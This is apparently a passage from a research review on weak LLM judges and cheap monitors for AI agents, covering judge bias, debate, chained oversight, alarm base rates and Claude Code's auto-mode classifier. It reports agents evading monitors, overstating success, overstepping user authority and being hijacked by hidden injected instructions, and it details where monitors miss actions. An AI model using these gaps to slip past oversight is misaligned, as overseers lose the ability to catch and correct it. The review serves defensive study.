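Zhou and colleagues then used judges to filter 64 attempts at each problem, and measured how much more accurate the accepted attempts were than the full set. The gains from Qwen2.5-7B were close to those from GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on the work of strong models. But in these cases neither judge raised accuracy by more than about ten percentage points. Very easy problems left little to correct, and in the other two cases both judges missed too many mistakes. Matching a large judge in a test is therefore a reason to use a small one only if the large one is useful.

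GPT-4o helped most when checking solutions from weak and medium models. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B before GPT-4o filtered their solutions and 2.5 points less accurate afterwards. Someone with a fixed budget may therefore do better using a small model to do the work and a large one to check it, which is the opposite of using a small model to oversee a large one.

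Training a small judge for the task doesn't remove the difficulty of judging stronger models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that most judges trained on older models' answers had trouble judging answers from newer, stronger models. It was easier for judges trained on newer models' answers to judge older ones.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

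A judge is most likely to accept a mistake that it would have made itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models answering a second set of questions, most with ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

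Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones did, even after accounting for models with the same developer. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of this overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on most questions, even if their errors have nothing in common. The measure, called CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's κ. When every question has *m* options, it is

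$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}},\qquad c_{exp}=\bar p_1\,\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the average probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. The terms $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities they assign to the correct option. The term $c_{exp}$ is how often they would agree by chance if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

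Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always fully confident. Then $c_{exp}$ is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If both are right on 75% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 10%, they agree on 85%, and $\kappa_p$ is (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.57. If their errors were independent, $\kappa_p$ would be 0.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without reference answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

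Much of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble the judges and also deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four larger ones. Similarity therefore seems to affect small judges' scores more.

But larger judges may share more errors with the models they check. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher $\kappa_p$ with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the study doesn't show which is stronger. It also doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its ability.

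A small model's labels can also help train a larger model to become more accurate than the small one. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion. The small models had first been trained on the tasks and had an average accuracy of 79.2%. The larger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5%, with bigger gains on tasks where the two models' errors differed more.

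### When a weak judge reverses a ranking

If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it can rank models stronger than itself in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same questions right and half of the rest, for a true accuracy of 90%. Model B gets the same questions right and three-quarters of the rest, for 95%. The judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, including when both are wrong, so A scores 80 + 10 = 90% and B scores 80 + 5 = 85%.

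In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that such a judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order if they all correctly answer every question it answers correctly. Real models don't fit this condition exactly, but the effect is still visible. Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU knowledge test questions correctly, got the order of the ten best models badly wrong. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

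Judges that read a full solution may favour strong models instead. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, judges accepted wrong solutions more often when they came from strong models, which would make those models look better than they are. Whether a weak judge favours weak or strong models thus depends partly on how it marks them. A related problem in search is that judges appear to favour rankers built on language models.

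High overall agreement with human labels doesn't rule out such errors. If a judge marks 95% of every model's answers correctly, its mistakes could all raise one model's score and all lower another's, so its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be right only if they are more than ten points apart. Leading models are often only a point or two apart, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing their order would take more than 99% agreement.

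### How many human labels can a weaker judge save?

Prediction-powered inference can correct a judge's average with a random sample of human labels. The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues shows that if the judge grades at least half of the answers correctly, but no larger a share than the evaluated model gets right, adding the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses random samples and treats the judge as a black box, however many answers the judge grades.

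They first show that the best possible gain from a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts is

$$\text{gain}\le\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. A gain of 2 means that 100 human labels plus the judge are as informative as 200 human labels alone.

A short calculation shows where the limit of two comes from. Take all the answers to which the judge gives the same verdict, and let *e* be the share of those verdicts that are wrong. The true scores in this group have a variance of *e*(1 − *e*), which is at least *e*/2 if *e* is no more than one half. Averaged over both verdicts, the variance that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore at least half of its overall error rate, or (1 − *a*)/2. The total variance of the true scores is *b*(1 − *b*), so

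$$1-\rho^2\ \ge\ \frac{1-a}{2b(1-b)}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2b}\quad\text{when } a\le b$$

The gain is then at most 2*b*, which is less than two. If one kind of verdict is wrong more than half the time, a similar calculation gives the same limit. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a judge no more accurate than the model can make 200 human labels worth at most 360.

A more accurate judge can replace more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes in marking as the model makes in answering, it can replace at most three in four. To replace nine in ten, it would have to make no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

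The gains in practice were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of human labels only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain then slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

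The theorem is about how the judge's accuracy at marking compares with the model's accuracy at answering, so it doesn't cover tasks where checking is much easier than answering. A small judge with an expert reference may mark more accurately than the evaluated model answers, even if the judge couldn't answer the questions itself. The gain can then exceed a factor of two, though the references also take human work.

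A cheap judge can still be good value if its biases are corrected. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, for finding the best items in a list, this cost less than using a frontier model at most levels of recall. The frontier model was worth using only for the last few percentage points of recall, and it found all the top items for about $0.42. At that price, the saving matters only to someone who ranks many lists.

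### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 to make strong models' answers easier for a weak judge to check. Two strong models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each model can point out flaws in the other's argument that the judge may not be able to find alone. The judge then has to settle only the disputed step, so debate works if it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend one.

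Kenton and colleagues tested this with language models as the weak judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They compared debate with judges answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. They were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. On other tasks, including mathematics and coding, the comparison between debate and judges answering alone gave mixed results.

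Debate therefore helped most clearly when the judge lacked information that the debaters could quote. It helped less reliably when the judge had all the information but lacked the skill to use it, which is the harder problem in overseeing a stronger model. The models in the study are more than two years old, so the size of these effects may be different with newer models.

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 on when debate still works against such obfuscated arguments. The paper's own method instead makes AI agents act more cautiously and uses statistical calibration to give formal guarantees while the agents are in use.

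### Oversight through a chain of models

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger model. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, for the particular game. If the overseer's rating is $E_o$ and the stronger model's is $E_s$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_s-E_o)/400}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. A model's rating in a game rises with its general ability, but only from the point where it can play competently to the point where further ability makes no difference.

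A chain of overseers could divide a large gap into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step is safer than one large jump, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the gap is 400 points and the rules of the game give the overseer an advantage worth 300. Direct oversight then succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time. With three equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 38%.

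If the rules give the overseer no advantage, adding steps to a chain of models makes oversight less likely to succeed, because even an overseer as strong as its opponent loses half the time. A chain therefore needs tasks that favor the overseer, such as those where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

Engels estimates how often such chains would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

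| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The overseer's success rates fall further when the models being overseen are stronger. These rates come from simplified games and a fitted model, so they are not forecasts for real systems, where the overseer may have other safeguards. But the rate for debate is about five times the rate for finding hidden flaws in code, so a weak overseer's success depends heavily on the task as well as on the gap in ability.

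## How reliable are cheap monitors of AI agents?

Cheap monitors stop most of the blatantly dangerous actions that developers have tested them on, but nobody knows precisely how much real misbehaviour they miss. Real cases are too rare to give a good estimate, and because they are so rare, most alarms are false. The evidence from search is less reassuring for monitors, because their users act on single alarms rather than averages.

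### Why most alarms are false

Suppose AI agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. The last column assumes that a person spends five minutes on each alarm:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
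|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 16 hours |

Catching all 100 harmful actions would add only ten alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000. In general, if a share *π* of actions is harmful, and the monitor has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

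$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

When harmful actions are rare, about half the alarms are real if *f* is roughly equal to *rπ*, which is 0.009% in this example.

The share of sessions with harmful agent behaviour varies widely between groups of users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a model judge to look for misconduct in about 8,600 real coding sessions, including "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens the review of its work without permission. The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and 0.0% of those from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. For severe cases of overstating success, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%.

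If 2% of sessions are bad, about two-thirds of the sessions flagged by a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will actually be bad. If 0.1% are bad, only about 8% of the flagged sessions will be. A team that tests a monitor on a sample with many bad sessions may therefore overestimate how often its flags will be correct in ordinary use.

False positives could also account for some of the misconduct Zhang reports. The judge found almost nothing in Transluce's own sessions, so its false-positive rate there can't be much above 0.1%. The rate could be higher on the public sessions, which come from different users.

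### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A monitor's recall means little without its false-positive rate, because lowering the threshold for an alarm raises recall. The fair way to compare monitors is to set a false-positive rate that people can handle and measure each monitor's recall at that rate. If a team can check 1,000 false alarms per million harmless actions, the rate is 0.1%. The team runs each monitor on a large set of harmless actions, finds the score that only 0.1% of them exceed, and then finds what share of known harmful actions score higher.

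Measures that average over all thresholds can hide poor performance at thresholds with low false-positive rates. Suppose a monitor scores a random harmful action above a random harmless one 91% of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor catches 33% of harmful actions at a false-positive rate of 1% and only 12% at 0.1%.

The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure because harmless actions are plentiful, but recall is harder. To estimate a recall of 90% to within five percentage points, a team needs about 140 known harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to label about 1.4 million random actions to find that many. Developers therefore use cases that somebody happened to notice, or they write artificial ones. Misbehaviour that nobody noticed may be harder to detect than both kinds.

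### The action classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a model approves or blocks the action instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless actions such as reading files skip this check, as do edits inside the project folder, which users can review and undo. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests.

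The classifier first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model looks again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere:

| Classifier | False positives, real traffic | Missed, real oversteps | Missed, artificial data theft |
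|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the real oversteps that the quick check had caught. Both steps use the same model, so the difference comes from the reasoning and the changed instructions, not from model size. Sonnet 4.6 isn't a small model, and only one judge in the citation test by Leung and colleagues cost more. Auto mode saves money mainly by skipping safe actions and deciding most of the others with one token.

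The miss rate of 17% is much less certain than the false-positive rate. It comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, while the false-positive rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. The 52 cases are also ones that an employee had refused or that somebody flagged later, and Anthropic used the same cases to tune the quick check, so the miss rate on new cases could well be higher.

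In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Changes to the prompt did not fix this without unacceptable drawbacks.

The classifier's errors also depend on its input. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Adding those made it worse at catching oversteps. It missed the fewest oversteps when it read only the commands, but it then also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

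In auto mode, a mistaken block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. A person steps in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 checked actions would run into about one mistaken block on average, compared with 17 if the quick check worked alone. A 0.4% rate would be too high if a person had to investigate every alarm, because with one harmful action in 10,000, about 98% of the blocks would be mistakes.

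### Classifiers and human reviewers

Asking people to approve each action is a weak alternative to a monitor. In a coding study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode missed only six of the commands that the testers refused, so using both checks would have blocked 943.

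False alarms may help explain why people did so badly. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests, nearly all of which are probably harmless. A monitor that sends people thousands of false alarms could make them careless in the same way, and they would then miss dangerous commands that the monitor had caught.

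The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users have. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the test results, but people may use the two modes for different kinds of work.

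### How the choice of test changes the miss rate

The 11% of commands that auto mode missed in the study with testers were blatant. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses, and auto mode at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Part of the improvement came on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it wasn't only the result of memorising Apollo's examples.

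A test built around ambiguous requests gave a far worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the test second-hand. The agent exceeded its authority in 142 of 253 actions, and auto mode blocked only 27 of these, a miss rate of 81%. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions.

The counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through unchecked, so a better model would not have caught them. Of the actions it did check, the classifier blocked 30% of the excessive ones and 32% of the acceptable ones, which is no better than chance. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they suggest that a monitor that is good at recognising dangerous commands can still be very poor at judging what a vague request permits.

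OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material that the agents would read. They succeeded in 19.0% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with no reviewer and in 5.8% with Auto-review, so the feature stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the monitor had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

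### A search through 481 million transcripts

Monitors can also look for misbehaviour after it has happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

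To look for more cases, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This cheap first step flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending half a minute on each flagged transcript would have needed nearly 40 years of full-time work.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A search with a 50% chance of finding each incident would find all four about one time in 16. The company also knew about the incidents when it designed the search, and the first step would have missed any incident that left no trace of internet access in the transcript.

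An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found that set later, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As with the unchecked actions in auto mode, even an accurate monitor can't catch problems in material it never receives.

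### Can a model check whether reasoning is readable?

Current reasoning models produce a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. If an agent writes its plan there, a monitor may not need to infer the plan from the agent's commands alone. Detecting bad intent should then be easier, as long as the text is understandable and leaves out nothing important.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model rate the legibility and coverage of reasoning from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user could follow the reasoning, which must be in the language of the question. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer. A complete argument in an unfamiliar language can therefore score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

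The researchers at Google DeepMind used only hard problems that the models had solved. On easy problems, a model may not need the reasoning it writes, and on failed ones, the reasoning may be confused only because the problem was too hard for the model. They checked the rater by damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or translating it into an invented language cut legibility to half of the maximum or less, and deleting steps lowered coverage.

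With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater, five reasoning models scored 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. Emmons and colleagues got similar results with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is direct evidence that a cheaper model can rate these qualities, but it is weak because a rater that gave everything the maximum score of 4 would have produced similar scores. Comparing the two raters on the damaged texts would be more informative.

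Coverage is probably the harder quality for a small model to rate. To notice a missing step, the rater has to understand the solution, and judges without a reference answer do worse on questions they can't answer themselves. High scores also don't show that a monitor would catch misconduct, because Emmons and colleagues measured how readable the reasoning is by default and not how readable it is when a model tries to hide something.

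### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders have seldom been able to check developers' claims about their internal monitors. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), these monitors have become the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally, and developers often build them from their own internal models. Such monitors needn't be small, but they may share errors with the agents they watch.

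Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitors that read records afterwards and classifiers that block actions. It considers mitigation likely for catastrophic harm from known misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend), but only "somewhat likely" for harm from severe misalignment that is present everywhere and undiscovered.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

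Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers lowered their opinion of the monitoring after seeing more of the evidence, which is a reason for caution about published figures. But their judgment doesn't show that any particular error rate is wrong, and it isn't specifically about auto mode.

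monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent running outside its developer's control, and can themselves be trusted. The examples from auto mode and the transcript search suggest that coverage deserves as much attention as the choice of model.

### Which lessons from search carry over?

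Averaging still helps when people use a monitor's labels to estimate how often agents misbehave, as Zhang did. In that role the monitor is a judge, and people can correct its average using a sample of human labels. But when misbehaviour is rare, even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate the estimate. If 0.1% of sessions are bad, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate will flag about 0.6% of them all, roughly six times the true figure.

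Search data can't show how well a model performs at the low false-positive rates that monitors need. With the shortest prompt that Alaofi and colleagues tested, GPT-4o accepted about 15% of the non-relevant passages, 150 times as many as it would at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Human search labels are also too noisy to measure such low rates. If Benescu and de Jong are right about the 89 assessor errors they found in the TREC 2019 collection, a perfect judge would appear to have a false-positive rate of more than 1% on that collection. Two models that match human relevance labels equally well could therefore differ greatly in how well they work as monitors.

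Small judges' overconfidence could be a particular problem for monitoring. If a monitor were as confident in its mistakes as Gemma was on search passages, no useful threshold would limit its false alarms to 0.1%. The monitoring studies above did not measure whether small monitors of agents are this overconfident, so this concern is an inference from the search results for Gemma.

The cyberattack test by Kramár and colleagues provides some direct evidence on size from a related task. The smallest of three Gemini models was clearly worse than the middle one, but the largest was not consistently better, which resembles the pattern in search. However, the test covered users' requests in one field, and large models clearly outperformed small classifiers in *SafePro*. The idea that a fairly small model is good enough to monitor agents' actions therefore still rests mainly on analogy with other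 tasks.

Leniency may also carry over to monitors, but its effect depends on the question they are asked. A model that answers yes too often will raise false alarms when asked whether an action is dangerous, and will miss harmful actions when asked whether the user authorised them. Auto mode's mistakes about consent resemble those of relevance judges that accept a passage because it contains the query's words. The resemblance doesn't prove that leniency carries over, but developers could test for it by asking a monitor both questions about the same actions.

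Unlike a passage in a test collection, an agent may also adapt to its monitor, so a miss rate measured on past behaviour may not hold later.

A direct test of size would give a small and a large monitor the same instructions and information, set both to a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the same harmless actions, and compare their recall on the same harmful ones. Even this test would need more than 52 known cases to detect a modest difference. If the large monitor caught everything the small one did, it would have to catch at least six more cases, or 12% of the total, for the difference to be statistically significant.
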